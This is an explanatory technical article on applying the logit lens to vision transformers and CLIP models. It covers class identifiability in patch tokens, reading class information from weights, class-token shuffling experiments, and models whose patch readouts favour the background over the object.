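# Logit-lens readouts of vision transformers and how they compare with ablation

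## How a vision transformer reaches its answer, and what a logit lens reads

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that splits an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, using the transformer architecture first built for text. ViTs classify photographs and also process the images in systems such as CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. A ViT computes a dozen or more layers of intermediate vectors between the pixels and the answer, and none of these vectors has an obvious meaning. The logit lens is one of the simplest tools for interpreting them. It takes the part of the network that turns the last vector into class scores and applies it to earlier vectors, which yields a provisional answer for each layer. Researchers can also study the same layers through ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and measuring how the answer changes.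 The two methods do not necessarily identify the same parts as important.

### From an image to 1,000 class scores

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT in three sizes. The smallest, ViT-Base, has 12 blocks, and ViT-B/16 is the version that uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. (The two 768s match by coincidence; ViT-Large uses vectors of 1,024.) The network adds a learned position embedding to each token, because the token doesn't otherwise encode where the patch was in the image. It also puts a class token (CLS), which starts out the same for every image, at the front of the sequence, so 197 vectors enter the first block.

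Each block consists of an attention layer and a small feed-forward network, the MLP layer. Write $x_l$ for the tokens after block $l$. Then

$$x'_l = x_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_{l-1})), \qquad x_l = x'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{LN}(x'_l)), \qquad l = 1,\dots,12.$$

LN (layer normalisation) subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Only the attention layer passes information between tokens. It has 12 heads. For each token, each head computes weights over all 197 tokens, takes the weighted average of their contents, and maps the result back to 768 numbers. The MLP layer works on each token separately, expanding it to 3,072 numbers and then reducing it back to 768.

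Both equations have the form "old state plus something new". If $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention layer and the MLP layer of block $k$ add to a given token, the final state of that token is a plain sum:

$$x_{12} = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{12} (a_k + m_k).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. What one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. They studied language models, but the same algebra applies to vision transformers. They also showed that an attention layer's output is a sum with one term per head, and *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) writes the ViT block this way. ViT-B/16 therefore has 156 components that each add their own vector to the stream (144 heads and 12 MLP layers).

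The output head takes the class token after block 12, normalises it once more, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard dataset of labelled photographs. (The formulas here omit a constant offset for each class because it doesn't affect what follows.) The products are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer during pre-training and replaced it for fine-tuning with a single linear layer, which makes the next step easy.

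### Applying the output head early

Every state in the stream has the same 768 entries as the last one, so one can apply the head anywhere:

$$\mathrm{logits}_l = W \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_l).$$

The logit lens needs no training and almost no computation. For one image, each of the 197 tokens has 13 states (the input to the first block and the output of each of the 12 blocks), so the lens produces 2,561 lists of 1,000 scores.

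nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applying it to the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 predicts the next token of a text from a vocabulary of 50,257, and its largest version has 48 blocks. The decoded intermediate states went from nonsense in some of the earliest layers, to words of the right part of speech, to good guesses that the last layers only refined. In many cases the eventual answer already ranked high by the middle of the network. The post cautions that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it." In one passage where the word "plasma" had to recur, GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but the lens ranked it low until almost the last layer. The network must have carried the word along in a form that the output head does not pick up.

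What the lens leaves out becomes plain next to the exact calculation. The model's real output, written from the point of view of layer $l$, is

$$\mathrm{logits}_{12} = W \cdot \mathrm{LN}\Big(x_l + \sum_{k>l} (a_k + m_k)\Big).$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) defines the logit lens as the result of setting the sum of the later layers' updates to zero. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every input, the head learns to rely on that vector during training, but an early state reaches the head without it. The normalisation also divides each state by its own spread, so a small early vector and a large late one reach the head at about the same scale, and a confident early reading need not come from a strong signal in the stream.

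The method assumes that the blocks refine one running prediction and keep it in the same coordinates throughout. The post shows how this could fail: a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function, but the output matrix could not then decode the intermediate states. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the stream unchanged, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones, so both make such rotations less likely. The original ViT has a residual connection around every layer and was trained with a weight decay of 0.1, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues call high.

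This makes the assumption plausible for ViTs but far from certain. All standard transformers have residual connections, yet Belrose and colleagues found that the lens fails on some language models. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. With BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. Their tuned lens addresses this by applying a trained correction for each layer before the output head. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) goes further, arguing that a transformer's residual stream reaches the coordinates of the output vocabulary only very late and that models do most of their computation outside those coordinates. This claim is also about language models, but if it held for ViTs, the early rows of a logit-lens plot would mostly show the result of applying the output head to vectors that are not yet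 in the output coordinates.

### How images differ from text

A ViT is close enough to a language model that the formula needs no change. What a reading means does change, for three reasons.

In a ViT, every token can draw on every other token from the first block on, whereas a token in GPT-2 can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Joseph (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, notes that it can be unclear which way information is flowing in a ViT. A logit-lens reading at a patch reflects whatever information has accumulated at that position, including information from other patches. If the lens reads "elephant" at a patch of grass, that information may have come from the elephant next to it.

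A ViT also has no vocabulary for visual content. A language model's output vocabulary covers everything that can occur in its input, and GPT-2 even uses the same matrix to translate in both directions, which is why its very first states decode to the input words. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) point out in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* that a ViT's map from pixels to tokens is unrelated to its map from tokens to classes. In the extreme case, the class token before block 1 is identical for all images, so the lens gives the same reading for every image. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The lens can only score the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so one of them always gets the top score, even if none of them fits.

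When a model has few classes, the logit lens also misses much of the stream. Vilas and colleagues studied, among other models, a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so the matrix $W$ has only 100 rows. If the vectors have 768 entries, as in ViT-Base, the normalised state can change along at least 668 independent directions without affecting any logit. The lens can read more in systems that feed image tokens into a language model, because one can decode those tokens against the language model's full vocabulary. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) decodes tokens from the region of a plate this way and, from the middle layers on, gets "plate" as well as "white" and "round", which a plain classifier has no entries for.

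The last difference is probably the most serious. A language model predicts at every position, so training fits the output head to the final state of every token. A ViT classifier predicts only at the class token, so the head is never applied to patch tokens during training. Patch tokens affect the loss only when the class token or other patches attend to them, and attention transforms them with its own learned matrices. A patch token can therefore be very useful to the class token without being anywhere near the correct class's row of $W$.

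In the last block, the class token draws on the patch states that block 11 produced. Nothing uses the patch states that block 12 produces, so no training signal reaches them, although the block computes them with weights tuned for the class token. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) therefore takes patch readings from the second-to-last layer in most ViT classifiers. One exception is DINOv2, a ViT first trained on images without labels. Its classification head takes the class token together with the average of the last layer's patch tokens, so the loss does reach them. In either case, applying the logit lens to patch tokens (the patch readout) uses the head in a way it was not trained for, so whether it works has to be tested on each model.

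### The output head in CLIP

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts. In the ViT versions, a linear projection $P$ maps the final image vector into a space that the two encoders share, and the score of a text is its scaled cosine similarity with the image:

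$$\mathrm{score}_c = s \cdot \cos\big(P \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_{12}),\; t_c\big),$$

where $x_{12}$ is the final state of the class token, $t_c$ is the embedding of a text such as "A photo of a cat." and $s$ is a learned factor that the training procedure caps at 100. To classify an image, one embeds a sentence for each candidate class and takes the highest score. Radford and colleagues observe that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier. The text embeddings play the part that the rows of $W$ play in an ordinary ViT, and the logit lens carries over directly: put an earlier state, or a patch token, in place of $x_{12}$.

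This removes the limit of 1,000 classes, since one can test a state against any phrase, including "white" and "round". During training, the encoders had to give each image a higher similarity to its own text than to the other texts in a batch of 32,768 pairs, and likewise for each text and its image. Because the loss depends on differences between similarities, a single value means little until one compares it with the values for other phrases, which the researcher has to choose. The bigger problem, as before, is that the loss compares the text with one vector per image, and the patch tokens had no part in that comparison.

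### Reading a state and intervening on it

The network may not use the information that can be decoded from a state. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides the field's techniques on this basis. Observational techniques, such as the logit lens, leave the computation unchanged and show what a model represents. Interventional techniques change an activation and measure the effect on the output, which shows what the model uses. Ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input, is interventional. So is activation patching, which inserts a state recorded on one input into a run on another.

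Their own demonstration, on a language model, shows a small mismatch between the logit lens's top-ranked word and the state's effect on the answer. They take the state at the word "Tower" in layer 20 of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. When they insert that state into a run on the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of", the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Someone who saw only the top-ranked word would have expected the state to carry the country, but it carried enough information about the city to change the answer.

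Joseph reports a comparable intervention on ViTs, in which patching the class token's entry in a single head of a late layer flipped the model's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". Reading the stream alone could not have shown that changing this entry would change the answer. How general the effect is remains an open question, which Joseph lists for further work.

Logit-lens readings alone can't establish which layers cause a change in a model's performance. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. They then applied the logit lens to the class token at every layer. The correct class ranked first at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models than in the original, and the models trained on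 the heaviest blur pulled ahead in the middle-to-late layers. Gao and colleagues suggest that the mechanism behind the improvement may be in those layers, but say that this needs further investigation. They are right to be cautious, because the layers where an answer becomes readable may compute it, or may only translate the result of earlier layers into class coordinates. Replacing the fine-tuned layers with the original ones, one at a time, would help distinguish these possibilities.

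What the lens reads can differ from what the model uses in two ways. A class may be readable from a state that later blocks overwrite or ignore, and a component may be indispensable without ever producing a readable class. For example, Joseph found first-layer heads whose attention follows the corners and edges of the image, and ImageNet has no class for corners. *MicroLens* (2026), a viewer for language models, lets users read and edit every state in the residual stream, so they can test a reading immediately. For ViTs, the test is to find when the lens and ablation rank layers, tokens and components alike. The lens ranks them by how strongly the right class shows in them, and ablation ranks them by how much the answer suffers when they are removed.

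## Reading class predictions from intermediate tokens

In 2023, Vilas and colleagues took seven ViT classifiers, decoded every token after every block into a ranking of the classes, and measured how high the correct class ranked. They knew of no earlier work that had read an image classifier this way, and later studies have reused both the procedure and the measure. Much of what researchers believe about class information in patch tokens comes from this study, but its experiments on where that information originates used only ViT-B/32, a 12-block model with coarse patches of 32 × 32 pixels.

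### Class identifiability

The procedure is to apply the logit lens to a token's state $x$ and sort the classes by score. Vilas and colleagues call a class's row in the matrix $W$ its class prototype. They define a token's class identifiability as

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes and $k$ is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one.

Suppose a model has four classes, and a patch from a photograph of a zebra scores 3.1 for horse, 2.4 for zebra, 0.2 for bus and −1.0 for teapot. One class scores higher than the correct one, so $r = 1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. With 1,000 classes, second place gives 0.999, and a token with a random class ranking averages about 0.5.

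Even a high value of $r$ can therefore leave many wrong classes ranked above the right one: with 1,000 classes, $r = 0.95$ means that 50 of them score higher. *Lab Note* (2026), a write-up of experiments on class tokens, repeats the measurement on ViT-B/16. At layer 5, the class token's identifiability is about 95%, but the correct class ranks first for only about 10% of images. The readout at that layer narrows down the class but usually doesn't identify it. Vilas and colleagues also report a stricter figure, the identifiability rate, which is the percentage of tokens with $r = 1$. With 1,000 classes, a random ranking would have a rate of 0.1%.

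Both figures depend only on the order of the scores, so a patch where "zebra" leads narrowly counts the same as one where it leads by a wide margin.

One detail of the method remains unsettled. ViT-B/16 normalises the class token before the output head, so an exact logit lens gives class $c$, with row $w_c$, the score

$$w_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i w_{c,i}\,\gamma_i\,(x_i - \mu) + w_c \cdot \beta,$$

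where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. The formula that Vilas and colleagues print is just $w_c \cdot x$. Dividing by $\sigma$ alone would not change a ranking. But $\gamma$ changes how much each entry counts, and $w_c \cdot \beta$ gives each class its own head start, so the two versions can rank the classes differently. The omission may only be shorthand, since their formula for the model's real output leaves the normalisation out too. The README of their code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists the scripts and models without mentioning it. Schaffer and colleagues state that they apply the final normalisation to patch tokens in every model that has one, which makes their readings easier to reproduce.

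### Patch tokens in the last block

Vilas and colleagues took five random validation images per class (about 4,600 in all) from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with outlines of the labelled objects. The table gives three measures: the identifiability rate of the patch tokens after the last block, the percentage of images with at least one patch token that ranks the correct class first, and the model's ordinary accuracy.

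| Variant | What distinguishes it | Identifiability rate | Images with at least one such patch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 32-pixel patches | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16-pixel patches | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | pre-training on better labels | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | fine-tuning on 100 classes | 90.35% | – | – |
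| Refinement | extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| GAP | averages the patch tokens instead of using a class token | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |

These rates are surprisingly high, because no training signal reaches these states in a standard ViT classifier. In the plain ViT-B/16, two thirds of them rank the correct class first out of 1,000. A likely reason is that all tokens share the same weights. The matrices that write the class into the class token also process the patches, so a patch that attends to the same places as the class token will receive much the same update. Vilas and colleagues did not test this explanation.

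The CIFAR-100 model has the highest rate, but it has only 100 classes, so a random ranking would get 1%. The Refinement model has a module built to align intermediate tokens with the classes, so its high rate is weak evidence about ordinary ViTs.

The global average pooling (GAP) model has the lowest rate, even though it's the only one whose classifier uses the patch tokens. The classifier uses only their average, so training favors an average that points to the right class. Half the patches can point to other classes as long as their errors cancel out. Using patch tokens for the prediction therefore does not by itself make each one readable.

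In all six models with figures, the share of images with at least one correct patch exceeds the model's accuracy. Vilas and colleagues conclude that even misclassified images keep information about the correct class in some of their patch tokens. That is probably true, but the comparison is lenient, because only one of ViT-B/16's 196 patches has to be right, while the model makes a single prediction. It would also help to know how often some patch ranks a plausible wrong class first. If images of wolves nearly always have a "husky" patch as well, the "wolf" patch is weak evidence that the model identified the correct class before misclassifying the image.

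In all seven variants, mean identifiability rose gradually from block to block for both patch tokens and class tokens, and identifiability varied more among the patch tokens.

### Where a patch gets its class from

A patch could match the correct class because of its own pixels or because of information it has taken in from elsewhere. To separate these possibilities in ViT-B/32, Vilas and colleagues set the attention weights from each patch token to every other patch token to zero. The identifiability rate in the last block fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from a random ranking. (They call this rate the mean identifiability, but the table lists 60.73% as the rate, and a mean score of 0.12% would put the correct class almost last everywhere.)

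They conclude that patch tokens can't develop a readable class in isolation. The result supports this, but the intervention is drastic. A 32 × 32 pixel square of fur or sky often isn't enough to identify an object, however the network processes it. The later blocks also receive states unlike any in training, which alone could make the readings unreliable. Cutting the connections one block at a time would show when the exchange between patches matters, and would disturb the network less.

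The class predictions read from patch tokens are not simply copied from the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. When Vilas and colleagues removed the attention between patch tokens and the class token, the patches' identifiability rate did not change. This also fits the GAP model's accuracy of 84.13% without a class token.

ImageNet-S outlines the objects in its images, so patches on the object could be compared with patches of the background. The correct class appeared earlier and more strongly on the object, but in the deeper blocks it was highly identifiable in both places. In the last block of ViT-B/32, it could be identified from 71.91% of object patches and 56.24% of background patches, even though the background patches do not show the object.

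Vilas and colleagues then removed one group of tokens from the input and measured the other:

| Tokens measured | Rate with the full image | Rate after removing the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Context patches | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Object patches rank the object's class first over a third less often when the background is removed, so they had been using it. In the lower row, with the object removed, 38.68% of the background patches still rank its class first. Vilas and colleagues infer that the class prototypes also encode typical surroundings, so savannah partly matches "zebra" even with no zebra in the picture. The object's outline may also contribute, because they removed the tokens after adding the position embeddings. The remaining patches therefore keep their positions and leave a gap in the shape of the object. Patches on the border can also contain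 slivers of it. Filling the gap with other content, or removing an equally large region of a different shape, would show how much the outline contributes.

A class name at a patch therefore does not locate the object, since it can also come from scenery that usually accompanies the class.

### Reading the weights instead of the tokens

The lens also works on the model's weights, without any image. Vilas and colleagues took this idea from research on language models, which treats a transformer's layers as a store of key-value memories. An MLP layer in ViT-Base has 3,072 hidden units. Unit $j$ has a vector of incoming weights $k_j$, the key, and a vector of outgoing weights $v_j$, the value. Leaving out constant offsets, the layer's output is

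$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{3072} g(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j,$$

where $x$ is the token's normalised state and $g$ is GELU, a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and suppresses negative ones. If the token matches key $j$, the layer adds a lot of $v_j$ to the stream.

Attention layers fit the same scheme with one complication. For token $i$, the weight on value $v_j$ in a given head is

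$$\sum_t A_{it}\,(k_j \cdot x_t),$$

where $A_{it}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $t$. The head compares the key with all the tokens and uses the attention weights to decide how much each match counts. A ViT-Base attention layer has 768 such pairs, 64 for each head.

Each $v_j$ is a vector that the layer can add to the residual stream, so one can compare it with the class prototypes directly. For each class $c$ and each layer, Vilas and colleagues computed

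$$\max_j \cos(w_c, v_j),$$

which measures how closely the best-matching value vector in the layer points towards the class. In the deeper blocks these scores were significantly higher than in a network with random weights, for attention and MLP layers alike, and the MLP layers had the higher peaks. The GAP model was the exception.

Some value vectors promote a group of related classes. One in the MLP layer of block 11 of ViT-B/32 has racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball as its top classes. Another has three species of spider, harvestman and spider web. Others are less consistent, such as one in ViT-B/16 that promotes guinea pig, beaver, hare and hamster but also catamaran. Vilas and colleagues found these examples by inspecting the layers by hand, so they don't show how common such consistent groups are.

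They left the keys uninterpreted, because a ViT's keys respond to patterns in its tokens, for which the list of classes is no dictionary.

A value vector that matches a class matters only if the model activates it on the right images. Vilas and colleagues therefore took the five most strongly activated pairs for each token in each layer and checked whether the correct class was among the top five classes of their value vectors. In the earlier blocks, this happened more often in attention layers than in MLP layers. The rate peaked in the second-to-last blocks for MLP layers and in the last blocks for attention layers, and the attention peak was generally higher. Together with the cosine scores, this suggests that MLP layers make strong class updates late and in fewer tokens, while attention layers make weaker updates that start earlier and reach more tokens.

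The late MLP layers also work more like a lookup table than the attention layers do. In 50% to 70% of cases, the top class of the second-to-last MLP layer's output was also the top class of one of its five most active memories. Except in the CIFAR-100 model, more than 70% of attention layer outputs had a top class that none of their five most active memories had, so most attention outputs are blends of memories.

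The residual stream shows a similar shift with depth. In early blocks, its top class after an update usually matched neither the layer's own top class nor the stream's previous one, so the prediction came from combining the two. In later blocks, the stream's top class more often matched that of a single layer. Attention influenced the stream most in the last block, and the MLP layers did so in block 11, or somewhat near the end in the 24-block model. Vilas and colleagues explain the MLP peak by saying that the last MLP layer can affect the classification only in the GAP model. This is true of the layer's updates to the patch tokens, which the other models don't use afterwards. But the layer also updates the class token, which their output head does use.

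Vilas and colleagues also counted, for each layer, the tokens for which the correct class scores higher in the layer's output than in its input. MLP layers came out below chance except near the end, but they may still have moved tokens toward the correct class, because the measure takes the layer's output before it is added to the input. Suppose that a token arrives with a score of 3 for the correct class and the MLP layer adds a vector with a score of 1. Ignoring normalisation, the token leaves with a score of 4, but the measure counts a decrease because 1 is less than 3. Because the measure can miss a layer's contribution in this way, the above-chance results for attention layers, found at some depths in every variant, are stronger evidence that those layers write the class.

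These scores measure only what the weights write in terms of ImageNet classes, so a low score does not make an early block unimportant. In every variant except GAP, correctly classified images had significantly higher agreement between active memories and the correct class in the second-to-last MLP layers. This correlation could arise because the memories produce the right answer, or because easy images raise every measure of the correct class together.

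### The emoji logit lens

Joseph, who developed the Prisma software library for this kind of work and wrote about it with Neel Nanda, displayed the patch readout as a picture. The emoji logit lens prints an emoji at each patch to match its top class. A second display colours the patches by logit size.

In Joseph's main example, a cat sits inside a toilet. After the final layer, the logit lens gives "cat" for the patches on the cat and "toilet" for the patches on the toilet. The result looks like a segmentation map, which assigns each region of an image to an object, although the ViT learned only to label whole images. Joseph calls the segmentation emergent and found similar maps for other images.

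The lens's prediction changes from layer to layer. Just before block 9, the patches are already read as an animal, but as a dog, and "cat" appears only before block 10. nostalgebraist saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, where later layers refined a roughly correct prediction. This example is only one image, though, and Joseph lists as an open problem whether some classes generally appear earlier than others.

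The logit lens mislabels the centre of a green apple as "bagel" and a group of children as "abaya", a garment. Joseph regards the second label as a biased prediction, perhaps due to the children's ethnicity, and as one consequence of having only 1,000 classes to cover everything. The emoji looks equally definite whether the top class fits the patch or is only the closest of 1,000 poor matches.

These maps seem to conflict with the finding that 56% of context patches in ViT-B/32 rank the labelled object first, because a map with so many background patches assigned to the object shouldn't follow its outline. The choice of picture may explain part of the difference. The toilet is itself an ImageNet class, so its patches have a better label available than "cat". Grass behind a zebra has no such label, so "zebra" can rank first there. Joseph's maps are selected examples whose overlap with the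 true outlines was not measured, so they show that a patch readout can separate objects, but not how often it does. Schaffer and colleagues measured this across many models and found some ViTs in which the background scores higher for the object's class than the object does.

In vision-language models, which pass image tokens to a language model, the readout no longer has to choose among 1,000 classes. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the language model's output head to each image token at each layer and treats the resulting probabilities as a description of what the model perceives in that patch. The experiments on ViT-B/32 give reason for caution about this interpretation, because a token can carry a label that its patch doesn't justify.

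Depth also means something different in these systems, because an image encoder has normally processed the picture before the language model's first layer receives it. An object that is readable in that layer hasn't necessarily been recognised quickly. A hat and a bowl are readable in the earliest layers, unlike the plate in *Encoded but Unused*, and "red" and "glass" become readable later. Three objects are too few to say why the plate takes longer.

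### Following the class token through the layers

Other studies read only the class token, which is the token the output head was trained to read. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) does this for ViT-L/16 on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. It argues that transformers settle their top-ranked outputs in order, first place before second place and so on. A classifier trained on the hidden states could predict well above chance which place the model was settling. This approach follows the model's final ranking, so it doesn't need a correct label, whereas identifiability does. The two measures can differ when the model gets an image wrong, because the eventual answer may be fixed early while the correct class never reaches the top.

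Gao and colleagues used the class token to study what fine-tuning on damaged images changes. They made six versions of ViT-B/16, three fine-tuned on blurred images and three on images with random noise, each at severity 1, 2 or 4. Each version saw 10,000 images for up to ten epochs. On 1,000 new blurred images, the blur-trained models did as follows:

| Model | Correct class first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
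|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Blur 1 | 72.5% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Blur 2 | 74.4% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Blur 4 | 75.3% | 92.9% | 95.4% |

Training on blur clearly helps. It is less certain that heavier blur helps more, since 1,000 test images are too few to reliably distinguish 74.4% from 75.3%. The gains did not carry over from blur to noise or vice versa, and accuracy on undamaged images barely changed.

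With the heaviest blur, top-1 accuracy rose by 10.4 points, but top-10 accuracy rose by only 5.1. The original model already had the right class among its ten best guesses for nine out of ten blurred images, which suggests that much of the gain comes from picking the right class out of those ten.

In the logit-lens readouts, the correct class ranks first at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models, and the difference is larger for blur than for noise. Gao and colleagues measured this only on images for which the correct class ranks first at some layer, so the set of images differs between models. If the fine-tuned models' sets include additional, harder images, those images should make their average layer later, so the selection probably doesn't explain the finding.

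A second analysis seems to conflict with this. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a state as a small number of active features, on the output of the second-to-last block. The similarities between each image's features and those of its blurred copy had almost the same distribution in the fine-tuned model as in the original, so they conclude that the improvement may not depend on a fundamental change in representation. But they compared the features of corresponding patches, while the logit lens reads the class token. Fine-tuning could leave the patch features largely unchanged and change how the class token combines them. A small change in the patches along a few directions that matter for the classes could also have little effect on an overall similarity score.

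*Lab Note* gives a strong reason not to read the layer-by-layer results as the prediction gradually forming in the class token. In five pre-trained ViTs, it shuffled the class tokens among the images in random batches of 128 at a chosen layer and then ran the remaining layers, so each image continued with a class token that usually came from a different image. Accuracy fell only when the shuffling took place in the last layers, even though linear probes (simple classifiers trained separately for each layer) could read increasing amounts of label information from the class token well before that.

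The class token therefore does hold information about the label early on, but the network hardly uses it. The network can lose the class token's contents halfway through and still recover the label from the patch tokens. This agrees with Vilas and colleagues' finding that patch tokens lose nothing when they can't attend to the class token. The probes also did much better than the final output head at the same layers, which suggests that the way the class token represents the label changes with depth.

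This allows another explanation for the fine-tuned models. The correct class may appear earlier in the class token merely because the patch tokens have become clearer, while the answer still depends on what the class token collects from them near the end of the network. A direct test would be to shuffle the class tokens of the original and fine-tuned models at the middle-to-late layer where the lens shows the fine-tuned ones moving ahead. If accuracy on blurred images doesn't drop, the lead at that layer isn't what improves the answer.

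## When patch readouts point away from the object

In the ViT classifiers that Vilas and colleagues decoded, patches on the object matched its class more often than background patches did. Many other vision transformers show the reverse. Schaffer and colleagues decoded the patch tokens of 25 pre-trained classifiers and 41 CLIP-type models, and compared the correct class's score on the object with its score elsewhere. The score was usually higher on the object in 19 of the classifiers, but usually lower in four classifiers and every CLIP-type model. Those four classifiers still label images well, so a reversed patch readout can't be detected from a model's accuracy.

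### Scoring the object against the background

The measurement needs images with a known class and an outline of the object. Each patch $j$ gets a score $s_j$. In a classifier, this is the logit of the correct class. In a CLIP-type model, it is the cosine similarity between the projected patch token and the embedding of a sentence such as "a photo of an elephant". A patch belongs to the object, written $M$, if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline. All other patches are background. The two averages are

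$$S_{\mathrm{obj}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} s_j, \qquad S_{\mathrm{bg}} = \frac{1}{|M^c|}\sum_{j \notin M} s_j,$$

where $M^c$ is the set of background patches. The share $A$ is the percentage of images in which $S_{\mathrm{obj}}$ is greater than $S_{\mathrm{bg}}$. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if $A$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. The cut-offs simply divide the scale into equal thirds.

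$A$ depends only on which average is higher, so a tiny margin counts as much as a huge one. A value near 50% can also result from two opposite tendencies cancelling out. DINOv2-L/14 has an $A$ of 63.5% in its last layer, which makes it unexplainable, but this figure combines animal images, which are unexplainable on their own, with other images, which are aligned. One layer earlier, the animal images are inverted and the others are unexplainable.

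The measure also compares a single class's scores across patches, so it can disagree with class identifiability, which ranks all the classes at each patch. Suppose a patch on an elephant scores 3 for "elephant" and 0 for everything else, while a patch of dry grass scores 4 for "elephant" and 8 for "hay". The image counts as inverted because the "elephant" score is higher on the grass, but a map of each patch's top class would still put "elephant" on the elephant and "hay" on the grass. The opposite mismatch occurs in practice. ViT-B/32 has an $A$ of 97.5%, yet Vilas and colleagues found that more than half of the background patches in a ViT-B/32 rank the object's class first.

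### Patch tokens that training never reaches

In most ViTs, no training signal reaches the patch states after the last block, so Schaffer and colleagues took their main readings one layer earlier, except in DINOv2. They repeated the measurement on the untrained last-block states of 43 models, and every model stayed in the same regime, probably because the residual connection carries the block-11 state forward unless block 12 overwrites it.

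DINOv2's head takes a class token and a patch average side by side, so they replaced the class token with the patch token under study and left the average unchanged. To test this substitution, they trained new heads that take only the class token. With these heads, $A$ changed by at most 5.1 points, and none of the eight DINOv2 models changed regime.

### Results on real models

The images came from PartImageNet++, a collection of ImageNet pictures with annotated objects. The table gives a selection of the models.

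| Model | What distinguishes it | $A$, second-to-last layer | $A$, last layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 98.4% | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (in1k) | trained only on the 1,000 classes | 98.7% | 98.8% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (SAM) | sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% | 11.2% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | data-efficient training recipe | 92.2% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
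| DeiT-S/16 | same family, smaller | 1.4% | 2.2% | 90.6% |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | same family, smallest | 4.1% | 4.5% | 78.9% |
| CLIP-B/16 | OpenAI's CLIP | 2.0% | 14.3% | – |
| MetaCLIP-B/16 | CLIP-type model from Meta | 1.5% | 8.5% | – |
| SigLIP-B/32 | different contrastive loss | 22.5% | 14.6% | – |

The accuracies are useful only for comparing these models with each other, because they are higher than those on ImageNet's validation set. DINOv2-B/14, for example, gets 92.1% here but 84.3% on the validation set.

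The three ViT-B/16 classifiers share an architecture, but the one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is inverted. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. A ViT-B/32 trained with SAM is also inverted, with an $A$ of 14.4%. The in1k and SAM models also differ in data augmentation, so the comparison doesn't prove that SAM alone causes the inversion. In the DeiT models, $A$ falls from 92.2% in DeiT-B/16 to 1.4% in the smaller DeiT-S/16, so a readout that is reliable in one model may not be reliable in a different-sized version of it.

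The position encoding and the length of training can also affect patch readouts. *LookHere* (2024), which introduces an encoding that controls the direction in which each head attends, applied the logit lens to 1,000 images and compared patches on and off the object. The readouts differed between these patches with the new encoding, but with other encodings they did so only when the models were trained for much longer. This comparison used the rank of the correct class, so the dependence on training is not specific to $A$.

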